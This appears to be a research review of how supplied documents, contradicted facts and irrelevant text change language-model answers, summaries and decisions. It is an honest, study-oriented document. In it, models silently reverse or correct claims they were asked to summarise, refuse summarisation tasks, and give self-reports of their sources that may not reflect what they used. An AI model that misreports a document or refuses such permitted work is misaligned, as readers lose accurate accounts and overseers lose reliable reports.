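Asking the model whether it used the memo would be easier. *Context or Knowledge* investigates what a model's report of its source depends on. The researchers gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked each model whether its answer had come from "context" or "knowledge".

The researchers tested one possibility, that a model looks back at the document and checks whether it matches the answer. A model stores intermediate results for each piece of text it reads and uses them when processing later text. After a model had answered "Tokyo" from a false document, the researchers deleted the stored results for that document or replaced them with results from an irrelevant one, then asked for the source. None of the reported sources changed, even though the models could quote the replacement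 document.

The researchers next copied the stored results for the question and answer from a run in which the model had read a different document first. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, but their stored results differed. This time every report changed to match the other run, as did between 97.2% and 100% of reports on longer Wikipedia paragraphs. The reports therefore depended on a trace of how the model had processed the question and answer.

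The trace also seems related to whether the model answers from the document or from memory. In the two smaller models, the researchers found a direction in the stored results that separated "context" runs from "knowledge" runs. Shifting the results one way along this direction while the model was answering switched 71% and 51% of answers from the document's version to the remembered one, against the instructions. Shifting them the other way switched 85% and 73% of answers to the document's version.

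This makes self-reports more interesting than a guess made afterwards, but it doesn't make them accurate. The experiment kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report, so it couldn't measure how often reports are wrong. The expected report was "context" whenever the document stated the answer, even if the model already knew it, as with Paris being the capital of France. The trace may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used it, or some of both. A report of "context", like a correct citation for Berlin, therefore doesn't show whether the model used the document.

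After each answer, a tester can still ask the model which source it used, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect later outputs. If the model names the memo as its source but gives the same verdict when the depth changes from 6 metres to 2, naming the memo is no evidence that the depth determined the verdict.

### Measuring changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can measure how supplied text changes that state, without examining the output. Yeh and Li did this for three models, using 200 questions from each of four collections. They recorded each model's state just before it began to answer, first with no document and then with a relevant document, a distracting one (on the right topic but unhelpful) or a random one.

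Random documents usually shifted a model's internal state the most, while relevant ones shifted it fairly little. Large shifts tended to occur when the model abstained from answering. Given a random document, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer unaided. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, abstained on only 3.8% of such questions, and the large internal shift mostly disappeared. Much of the shift therefore seems to reflect a trained habit of declining to answer when the text doesn't help.

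Yeh and Li take the small shift that relevant documents cause in the model's internal state as a sign that these documents often have too little influence, especially on questions the model can't answer alone. Their own results make this doubtful. When given a relevant document, Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the trivia questions it had got wrong without one, so the document had a large effect on those answers even though the internal state moved little. A simple classifier could also distinguish states with a relevant document from states without one with high accuracy, so the shift was small but consistent.

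Internal distance thus has the same weakness as the distance between "can dock" and "cannot dock". A tester who ranked texts by how far they moved the model's internal state would put the random documents first. A more informative test would be whether changing the harbour's depth from 6 metres to 2 moves that state towards the one that normally comes before a "no".

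## Do models follow a central fact after it has been contradicted?

Models often follow a central fact after it has been contradicted, but they do so less reliably when they already have a firm answer of their own. Published rates vary greatly, partly because some studies count a response as a success while others count the same response as an error.

### Swapping the answer

The standard method is entity substitution, which replaces every occurrence of the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated this procedure. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

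They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers, and there were many. A model that gives the old answer 20% of the time, the new one 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time has a ratio of 0.29, even though it followed only half the edits. That is roughly how T5, the main model in the study, behaved on questions from its own training set. Some of its other answers came from nowhere. When a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

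On questions whose answers T5 had seen in training, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. On questions with unseen answers, the ratio for the standard model was only 1.5%. T5 was therefore mostly repeating answers from its training on this task, rather than ignoring passages in general. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. These 2021 rates are a poor guide to chat models, because chat models don't usually get their final training on a single set of questions.

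Random swaps can also be absurd. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, cite a passage edited so that the Lions' Thanksgiving opponent was "Heartbreak Hotel". They found that more sensible replacements, such as an answer that had been correct at another time, changed how closely models followed the passage. They concluded that a model uses its knowledge of which answers are reasonable even when it mostly copies from the passage.

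### Small errors and absurd ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) deliberately varied how absurd the altered facts were. Their nearly 1,300 questions were about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. A name such as Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

They asked six models each question with and without the document. The results, in percent, date from 2024:

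| Model | Follows a false document, though its own answer was right | Keeps its own right answer | Follows a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |

The last column is needed because a model could reject every false document by ignoring all documents. GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did, so a general tendency to follow documents can't explain the difference.

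Models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer, and Zhou and colleagues later found the same with their offsets. Models also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability a model gave that answer without a document. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. GPT-4o's 60.8% is therefore an average over small and absurd errors, and would have been different with another mix of them.

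FaithEval, by Ming and colleagues (2024), includes a counterfactual task that marks a model correct for following a false passage, such as one in which wood is magnetic, whereas ClashEval counts this as an error. Larger models were not consistently more faithful on FaithEval, so the trend that Longpre and colleagues found with T5 did not carry over directly.

### How firmly does the model remember its answer?

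A harbour that one model knows well may be unknown to another, so the same edit can contradict the first model's knowledge and merely inform the second. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, measured this separately for each model. They worded each question in seven ways, asked all seven without any document, and grouped answers that agreed. Memory strength is:

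S(Q) = Σ (N_i / 7) × log(N_i / 7)

N_i is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, the highest possible value. If six agree and one differs, S is about −0.41. If all seven differ, it is about −1.95. The study's "high" category runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions with unanimous answers. S measures how consistently the model answers, so a model can score 0 and still be wrong.

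They then gave the model a short statement contradicting its answer. For example, if the model had answered from memory that a season of *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, the statement gave the number as 15. The model then chose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". Using a short statement made it less likely that the model would keep its original answer because it had missed the contradiction in a long passage.

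All six models kept the remembered answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4, which had strong memories for many of the Natural Questions, kept its remembered answer for almost half of them. In earlier experiments, models kept the remembered answer less than 5% of the time when the false evidence was coherent. The multiple-choice format may explain some of the difference, since it shows the model the remembered answer again.

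Stating the false fact in several wordings also persuaded models more than repeating one sentence or adding details. This fits poorly with the idea that models treat text as evidence, because several wordings of a claim support it no better than one unless they come from independent sources. Editing a fact that a memo states in three ways may therefore have a larger effect than editing a fact stated once, even if both facts matter equally.

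### Summarising a claim the model rejects

In the studies described so far, models answer questions, and a model that gives the true answer may be helping the user. A summary, however, is supposed to report what a document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models' summaries do this, using 940 pairs of documents called FaithConflict. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The "confirming" document makes a claim that the model should agree with, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. The "opposing" document contradicts it, in this case by claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth.

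The model summarises each document in one sentence, and an LLM judge decides whether the summary is faithful. The score is:

FaithGap = (% of confirming documents summarised faithfully) − (% of opposing documents summarised faithfully)

A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, even if it adds a separate note that the claim is wrong.

The study covered 22 model versions from eight families, and all had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. At least 94% of their summaries of confirming documents were faithful, so they could do the task. When the researchers queried the commercial models in May 2026, the gap was 20.5 points for GPT-4o and 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

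Larger models had larger gaps in all five families where the researchers compared finished models of two sizes. The gap for Llama 3.1 was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion, while for Gemma 3 it rose only from 10.7 to 13.5. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, as the gaps at successive stages of training show:

| Model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
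|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it towards the preferred answer in each pair. The gap at least doubled during this stage in all four models. Before preference training, the gap was narrower in the larger Tulu model than in the smaller one.

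One possible cause is the safety material in the training data, which teaches models to refuse or correct harmful content. Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without that material. For documents containing dangerous or bigoted claims, the gap after preference training was 40.4 points with it and 32.9 without it. About four-fifths of the gap remained, so safety examples are at most part of the cause. Repeating a Tulu model's preference training with pairs that favoured faithful summaries worked better, cutting the model's overall gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. The researchers didn't measure whether this made the model worse at anything else.

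They also asked models to reason step by step before summarising, and reported that this made the problem worse in larger models with more safety training. Their figures are more mixed. The gap grew for 17 of the 22 versions, with the largest increase in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But it shrank for all four Tulu versions that had been through preference training.

With reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet's summaries that were faithful fell sharply for both groups, to 42.4% for confirming documents and 10.3% for opposing ones. The gap between the two rates hardly moved, from 32.3 to 32.1 points, so it hides a large change that affects both groups, as the central-minus-peripheral score does. Claude Sonnet often described the document as a parody or a fabrication, understandably, since some of these documents announce that a large international collaboration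 has established the determinant of a small matrix.

Reasoning had the opposite effect when models summarized 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. It lowered the share of unfaithful summaries for all seven models tested, from 40.9% to 30.5% on average. These posts had no confirming versions, so there was no gap to calculate.

### Does FaithConflict isolate disagreement?

According to Zahraei and colleagues, the documents in a pair differ only in whether the claim is true. That is nearly right for the mathematics, where the integral of x³ is x⁴/4 + C in one document and x⁴ + C in the other, but it is wrong for many of the social claims. For example, "Race does not determine behavior, intelligence, or character" is paired with "Black people are harder to work with". The second claim is false, but it is also insulting, much more specific and about a single group. A model might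 refuse to repeat it for any of those reasons, and a refusal counts as unfaithful.

The average gaps for different subjects help separate these effects. Across the 22 versions, the gap was 30.7 points for health, science and social claims, and 16.8 for mathematics and plain facts. The lower figure is the better estimate of the effect of disagreement alone, because a mathematical error doesn't insult anyone.

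The control group's result is harder to interpret. The group consists of contested questions on which models supposedly have no firm view, and its average gap was close to zero. But one of its "opposing" claims is that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes, which most chat models would presumably dispute. The researchers assigned claims to groups by judgement. They could have measured each model's view of each claim, for instance with the seven wordings that Li, Zhou and colleagues used.

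A cleaner test would make the same edit to facts that a model learned in training and facts that it didn't. Changing a depth from 6 metres to 2 contradicts what the model learned if the memo is about a famous harbour, but not if it is about Tarnwick, which doesn't exist. Tone or offensiveness would then be unlikely to explain any difference in how often the summaries give 2 metres.

The scoring probably enlarges the gap too. Under its instructions, the judge counts "according to the document" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful, though many editors would consider that phrase the proper way to report a doubtful claim.

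### Restoring the true name

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies plain factual errors in ordinary text. In its opening example, a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarise the work. A summary that calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period is true, but it hides the student's mistake from the teacher. The researchers call this "harmful factuality hallucination".

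They edited names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts by two methods. In one, GPT-4o suggested a plausible replacement of the same type. In the other, software added random noise to the original's embedding and used the single word nearest to the result as the replacement. They then searched each model's output for the original name and the replacement.

In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original in 5.35% of cases with the noise method and 2.11% with the plausible replacements. Those rates look reassuringly low, but about four-fifths of the edited names appeared in neither form, because a summary leaves most names out. Dividing by the cases in which at least one of the two names appeared gives a better idea of how often the model corrects a name that it mentions:

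| Model | Noise: % of all edits | Noise: % of names mentioned | Plausible: % of all edits | Plausible: % of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 19 | 1.5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 32 | 2.1 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 41 | 3.5 | 14 |

Larger models corrected more within each family, but the two Llama models barely differed when the replacements were plausible. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini corrected the most, so size alone doesn't explain the correction rates here either. The noise method may give higher rates because reducing a name to a single word can make it visibly wrong.

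Results on the other tasks were similar. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts instead of summarising them, it restored 10.5% of names with the noise method and 2.3% with plausible replacements. In a multiple-choice test with plausible replacements, it chose the name in the edited text over the original 67% of the time, compared with 79% for the smallest Llama.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that models correct central names more often. They counted a name as central if it appeared in a model's summary of the original text. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o restored 7.0% of central names and 2.1% of names overall. But central names are also the ones that summaries tend to mention. Among names mentioned, the rates are nearly the same, at 10.2% for central names and 9.7% overall. With the noise method, a gap remains, at 43% for central names and 32% overall.

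Models may make some of the corrections by copying the true name from later in the text rather than remembering it. Many names at the beginning of a Wikipedia article occur again later. In the first quarter of a text, GPT-4o undid 4.39% of plausible replacements, but only 1.67% when the researchers excluded names that appeared more than once.

### Why was the penalty near zero when models restated data?

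These results seem to conflict with those of Kochelka and colleagues, who found, using their better judge, that models described false data almost as faithfully as true data. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflict.

A model that only has to restate a few short statements has little to omit or reinterpret, and Kochelka and colleagues also told the model to use only the information given. FaithConflict's basic instruction was just to summarise the document. When Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document states, the share of GPT-4o's summaries of opposing documents that were faithful rose from 78.6% to 96.1%.

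The Czech and Slovak facts were also much less familiar to the models, which often failed to recognise the false statements as false. FaithConflict instead uses claims that nearly every model will have been trained on, such as that vaccines cause autism or that the Earth is flat. Given what Li, Zhou and colleagues found about memory strength, this difference alone should produce very different results.

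The scoring method also affects the results. Kochelka and colleagues averaged ratings from 1 to 5 and found a penalty of 0.049 points. The average would drop by that much if about one output in 80 fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, so a small penalty can include a few complete reversals. FaithConflict, by contrast, counts a mild "claims" as much as a summary that reverses the document. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though. If the summaries behind Claude Sonnet's gap of 32.3 points each lost just one point on the five-point scale, the penalty would be 0.32, more than six times what Kochelka and colleagues measured.

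The two findings are compatible. Models seem to repeat false statements about obscure matters quite faithfully, and to depart from a statement more when they detect that it is false or when it conflicts with their preferences.

### Four responses to a contradicted fact

A low rate of following the edit can mean several things. Take the passage in which the US declares war on Taiwan:

| Response | Example | Change from the original output |
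|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | "The US fought Taiwan." | Large |
| Keeps the old answer | "The US fought Germany." | None |
| Silently corrects the source | "The passage says that the US fought Germany." | None |
| Reports the conflict openly | "The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany." | Large |

Semantic shift can't distinguish the second response from the third. The answer "Germany" helps a user who wants to know about the war, but a user checking the passage for errors is misled if the model claims that the passage says "Germany". Semantic shift may also fail to distinguish the first response from the last, so a model that accepts every falsehood can score the same as one that flags them all.

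Other measures group these responses differently. The memorization ratio combines the two middle responses, and exact matching would count an open report of the conflict as an "other" answer. FaithGap counts an open report as faithful, as long as the objection is separate from the summary. A tester therefore needs to sort the outputs into these types before averaging, and to count refusals separately.

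Two models with similar rates of faithful summaries can fail in very different ways. On the opposing documents about health, science and social groups, 36% of summaries by the preference-trained 70-billion-parameter Tulu model were faithful, compared with 42% of Claude Sonnet's. Tulu silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude did so in only 1.3%, but refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents. A refusal is unhelpful, but the reader can tell that something is missing.

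Telling a model to stick to the document can stop it from disagreeing openly and make its summaries less faithful. Gemma 3 12B often reported a bigoted claim and added a note disputing it, and 86.9% of its summaries of opposing social claims counted as faithful. When Zahraei and colleagues instructed it to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own, the notes disappeared and the share of faithful summaries fell to 60.6%.

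## Do peripheral facts and irrelevant text also change the output?

Peripheral facts and irrelevant text do change outputs, though usually less than a contradicted central fact does. The average effect can be close to zero even when some individual answers change a lot.

No published study seems to have contradicted both central and peripheral facts in the same documents and compared how much the meaning of the outputs changed. Rauba and colleagues came closest when they edited patients' names and cholesterol values, but they measured how often a permutation test detected a change, not how large the change was. The other studies ran only part of the test. They deleted facts instead of contradicting them, contradicted only the central ones, or added irrelevant text.

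### Damaging the most relevant evidence

Radhika Shah tried the widest range of edits in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, judged 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah damaged the articles in four ways, each at 40% and 70% severity:

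- Random drop deletes sentences at random.
- Targeted drop deletes the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Misleading edit changes details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Replacement mix swaps sentences for random ones in the same language.

Llama's accuracy, in percent, included these results (a dash marks a figure that appears only in a chart):

| Evidence | English | German |
|---|---|---|
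| Undamaged | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| Replacement mix, 40% | – | 66.8 |
| Random drop, 40% | – | 49.5 |
| Targeted drop, 40% | 55.8 | – |
| Misleading edit, 40% | 22.1 | 30.5 |
| Misleading edit, 70% | 16.8 | 24.2 |

Across languages and models, misleading edits generally did the most harm, followed by targeted drop, random drop and replacement mix.

Only the comparison between random and targeted drop isolates the effect of relevance, because the two differ only in which sentences they delete. Targeted drop usually did more harm, so the models seem to have relied more on the sentences closest to the claim. Targeted drop and misleading edits affect the same kind of sentence, so the gap between them (55.8% versus 22.1% in English) reflects the difference between missing and false evidence. Shah did not test misleading edits to the sentences least similar to the claim, which would have completed the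 design.

In German, deleting random sentences lowered Llama's accuracy by 21 points, but replacing sentences with irrelevant ones lowered it by only 4. One possible reason is that Llama answers "Not Enough Evidence" more often when the article is shorter. That can be a sensible response to missing evidence, but it usually counts as an error here because most of the claims are false. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often a model answers "Refuted". Shah describes accuracy as covering only the refuted claims, but this can't be right for German, where 70.5% is 134 of the 190 claims and only 109 are labelled "Refuted".

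*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of relevant and irrelevant text. Two models were given the latest version of a fact along with other statements. Replacing an unrelated statement with an equally long, obsolete version of the fact lowered both models' accuracy, so length can't explain the drop. Whenever the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer was the obsolete value. Parametric knowledge may have contributed to these errors, because the obsolete values often matched what the models had learned in training, while the updates were invented.

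### How accuracy can hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change many answers without changing a model's total score. Suppose a tester asks four questions many times, with and without a page of irrelevant text. These numbers are invented:

| Question | Right without the text | Right with the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | −60 |
| 3 | 30% | 80% | +50 |
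| 4 | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

Ignoring signs, the average change is 30 points, and the model now usually gets question 2 wrong. The signed average doesn't show this effect because the increases and decreases cancel out.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes using text with no meaning at all. They made ten contexts out of random strings of letters, each about 10,000 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words). Each model answered every question 20 times with no context and twice with each of the ten contexts. For question i:

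Δ_i = (accuracy with the contexts) − (accuracy without them)

Instability is the average of |Δ_i| over all questions. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

Chance alone makes both measures positive, because absolute values can't cancel out and the worst tenth of questions will always include some unlucky ones. To estimate how much chance contributes, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew the answers for both conditions from those given without context, calculated the measures, and subtracted the results from the original values. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this correction lowered GPT-5.5's instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and its worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0. About half of the apparent effect was therefore noise, even with 20 answers per condition.

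Here are the corrected results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

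GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected questions. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

Different models had trouble with different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noise can't fully explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its own trials. A tester therefore can't use one model to find and remove the fragile questions before testing another. Changes tended to be somewhat larger on questions a model was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt.

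Meaningful text had similar effects when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random webpages or earlier questions and answers from the same collection. The questions and answers caused the most instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task. The length of the text also mattered, but even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. This would make sense if many of the errors caused by the nonsense text are arithmetic mistakes. Among the questions where GPT-5.4 did much worse with the nonsense text, an LLM judge attributed 61.6% of the new errors to calculation.

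Averaging right-or-wrong scores can hide the effect of a peripheral edit, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. If accuracy stays at 65% after the edit, the tester still needs to check whether the same questions were right before and after it. Semantic shift doesn't have this problem because it is a distance, which can't be negative, so changes can't cancel out in the average.

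### Words that become likelier because they appeared

Irrelevant text can affect an answer through contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in its context, relevant or not. Niu and colleagues named this tendency in 2025. If a model reads "Paris is part of France" and then the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the probability of "France" rises.

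Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with whole sentences. For a context sentence c with n tokens, followed by a question q, they calculated:

E = (1/n) Σ [ log P(c_i | c, q, c_1 … c_(i−1)) − log P(c_i | q, c_1 … c_(i−1)) ]

This is the average rise in the log-probability of each token in a sentence when that sentence has already appeared. The rise averaged 2.02 across six models, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely.

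A token can become 7.5 times as likely and still be very unlikely, so Liu and Chu also checked the models' actual answers. They used three kinds of context: a true statement about another subject, a false statement about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"), and the answer that the model itself had given without any context. They tested three models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned one. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

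| Context | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 80.3 |
| True statement about another subject | 35.6 | 76.2 |
| False statement about the question's subject | 29.9 | 63.0 |
| The model's own answer | 67.3 | 72.3 |

The instruction-tuned versions lost 4 points after an irrelevant truth and 17 after a relevant falsehood, so relevance seems to have made a large difference. The base versions lost 32 and 38 points, which suggests that almost any sentence could make them do worse. The base version of Gemma 2 9B did worse after the irrelevant truth (7.6%) than after the relevant falsehood (29.3%). This test comes close to comparing central and peripheral text, but the statements differ in truth as well as relevance. Adding a false statement about another subject, such as "Paris is part of Japan", would help separate the effects of truth and relevance.

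Giving a model its own answer in the prompt should change its output little, because it would have given that answer anyway. This held for most versions, but the instruction-tuned Gemma's score fell from 80.8% to 53.2%. Liu and Chu scored answers by searching for the expected words, so a reply such as "That's correct" would have counted as wrong, which could explain some of the fall.

Larger models were less likely to repeat the context sentence but more influenced by its topic. In the Qwen3 family, entrainment on opinion questions fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest, while the effect of an irrelevant opinion in the context on the probability of a different, relevant opinion rose from 0.06 to 0.27.

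Liu and Chu also traced much of the copying to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads cut average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11. In separate tests, switching them off raised average accuracy after an irrelevant true statement from 60.7% to 64.5%, but lowered it by 2.3 points when there was no context.

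### When a mention affects a decision

Mentioning an option can also make a model choose it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open-weight models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Each of the 24 tasks had one right answer and one inferior competitor, which either failed a requirement or cost more. The researchers then added reviews of the packaging, appearance and other features outside the requirements. The probability of choosing the inferior product changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

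| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| The inferior one | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Criticising the inferior product promoted it nearly as much as praising it. Contextual entrainment could produce this pattern, although Zheng and colleagues didn't study the mechanism. Reviews of the right product had little effect, but the models already chose it about nine times in ten, so there was little room for improvement.

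*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of similar sentences to separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of what is said about it. In choices about which group of people to save, the speaker in one prompt says, "I think I heard somewhere that people tend to prefer saving" a particular group. In the other, the speaker says only that they heard something about the group recently. The first sentence should have a much larger effect if content is what matters, but it didn't always when models answered without reasoning. For Llama 3.3 70B, a sentence that left out a survey's result moved choices more than the matching sentence that gave it, by 1.31 in log-odds.

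Zheng and colleagues found their largest effects in everyday workplace decisions, such as whether to check something again or keep extra resources in reserve. Before deciding, the model read an account of things going badly or well. These are the rates at which two models chose the less cautious option:

| Model | No account | Account of failures | Account of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
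| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |

These results don't clearly show a fault. Zheng and colleagues consider the accounts no reason to change the decision, but a manager who reads about shortages and delays might sensibly keep more stock. The decisions also had no right answer. The smaller effects in the product tasks are better evidence of a fault, because the requirements determined which product was right, but the commercial models weren't tested on those tasks.

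In another experiment, the open-weight models judged nine false claims about wind energy after reading passages about unrelated everyday activities. Acceptance of the false claims rose by about 4 to 27 points, depending on the claim. Acceptance of true statements rose by 14.2 points less on average, which suggests that the models weren't just accepting every kind of statement more often. But the comparison is slightly unfair because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left little room for an increase.

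Reasoning had helped with random letters, but in these decisions Qwen3-32B reacted more strongly to the accounts when it reasoned first. In the reasoning that Zheng and colleagues examined, the model called an account limited evidence but still used it to justify its choice. Unlike random letters, a story about a late delivery can be used as a reason for a choice.

### Irrelevant text on the right subject

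Irrelevant text tends to do more harm when it resembles the question. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and three other models with irrelevant passages at three levels of similarity to the question. The most similar passages were the most distracting. For the Tarnwick question, a sentence about the depth of the next harbour along the coast would therefore be a harder test than one about library hours.

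Even the sentences surrounding the relevant ones can lower performance slightly. In *Bactrainus* (2025), two Llama models answering questions that required several facts did best when given only the supporting sentences. Giving them the full paragraphs lowered the smaller model's score by 2.1 points and the larger model's by 0.8, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Adding unrelated paragraphs lowered the scores further, to 57.2 and 58.6 when the models received all the supplied paragraphs. Deleting peripheral facts could therefore improve an answer even if the model hadn't treated any of them as evidence.

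Peripheral text can help when the task is to judge importance. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) had models rate the relevance of workplace messages. They scored 0.077 higher on the study's accuracy measure when half of the messages in the prompt were unimportant than when all were important. When all were important, models tended to rate everything too highly. If a tester removed the unimportant messages, the ratings would change because the models had lost useful context.

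Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), relevant context rotated this direction more than random context did. Yeh and Li found that random documents usually moved the internal state furthest, but they measured how far the whole state moved, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

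### Changed opinions after a long read

In a long text, many sentences could each have a small influence. Geng and colleagues studied this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* with 51 survey questions on political topics such as gun control and single-use plastics. Six models said whether they supported or opposed each position, read a text of up to 80,000 words, and answered again. The texts came from 14 political and historical topics, half leaning conservative and half progressive. The share of answers that changed was:

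| Model | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% |

Some of these answers might have changed if the researchers had simply asked again, which matters most for the lower figures. A changed answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, because political books contain arguments that a reader may find convincing. Geng and colleagues examined some texts at several lengths. Reading more of the conservative texts generally changed more answers, while answers tended to change early or not at all with the progressive ones.

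To find out which sentences were responsible, they ranked every sentence by its similarity to the survey topic. They then either masked the top sentences or gave the model only those sentences. This analysis covered two models, six texts and ten topics. Here are some of the results, as the percentage of answers that changed:

| Text supplied | Grok 4, conservative texts | Grok 4, progressive texts | DeepSeek, conservative texts | DeepSeek, progressive texts |
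|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.0 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Top 50 sentences masked | 83.3 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Top 200 sentences masked | 90.0 | 53.4 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Only the top 50 sentences | 90.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Only the top 200 sentences | 90.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Masking had no consistent effect. Geng and colleagues conclude that the changes come mainly from the text's broader framing, not from specific information about the topic. If they are right, sentences that a tester would call peripheral have a large combined influence.

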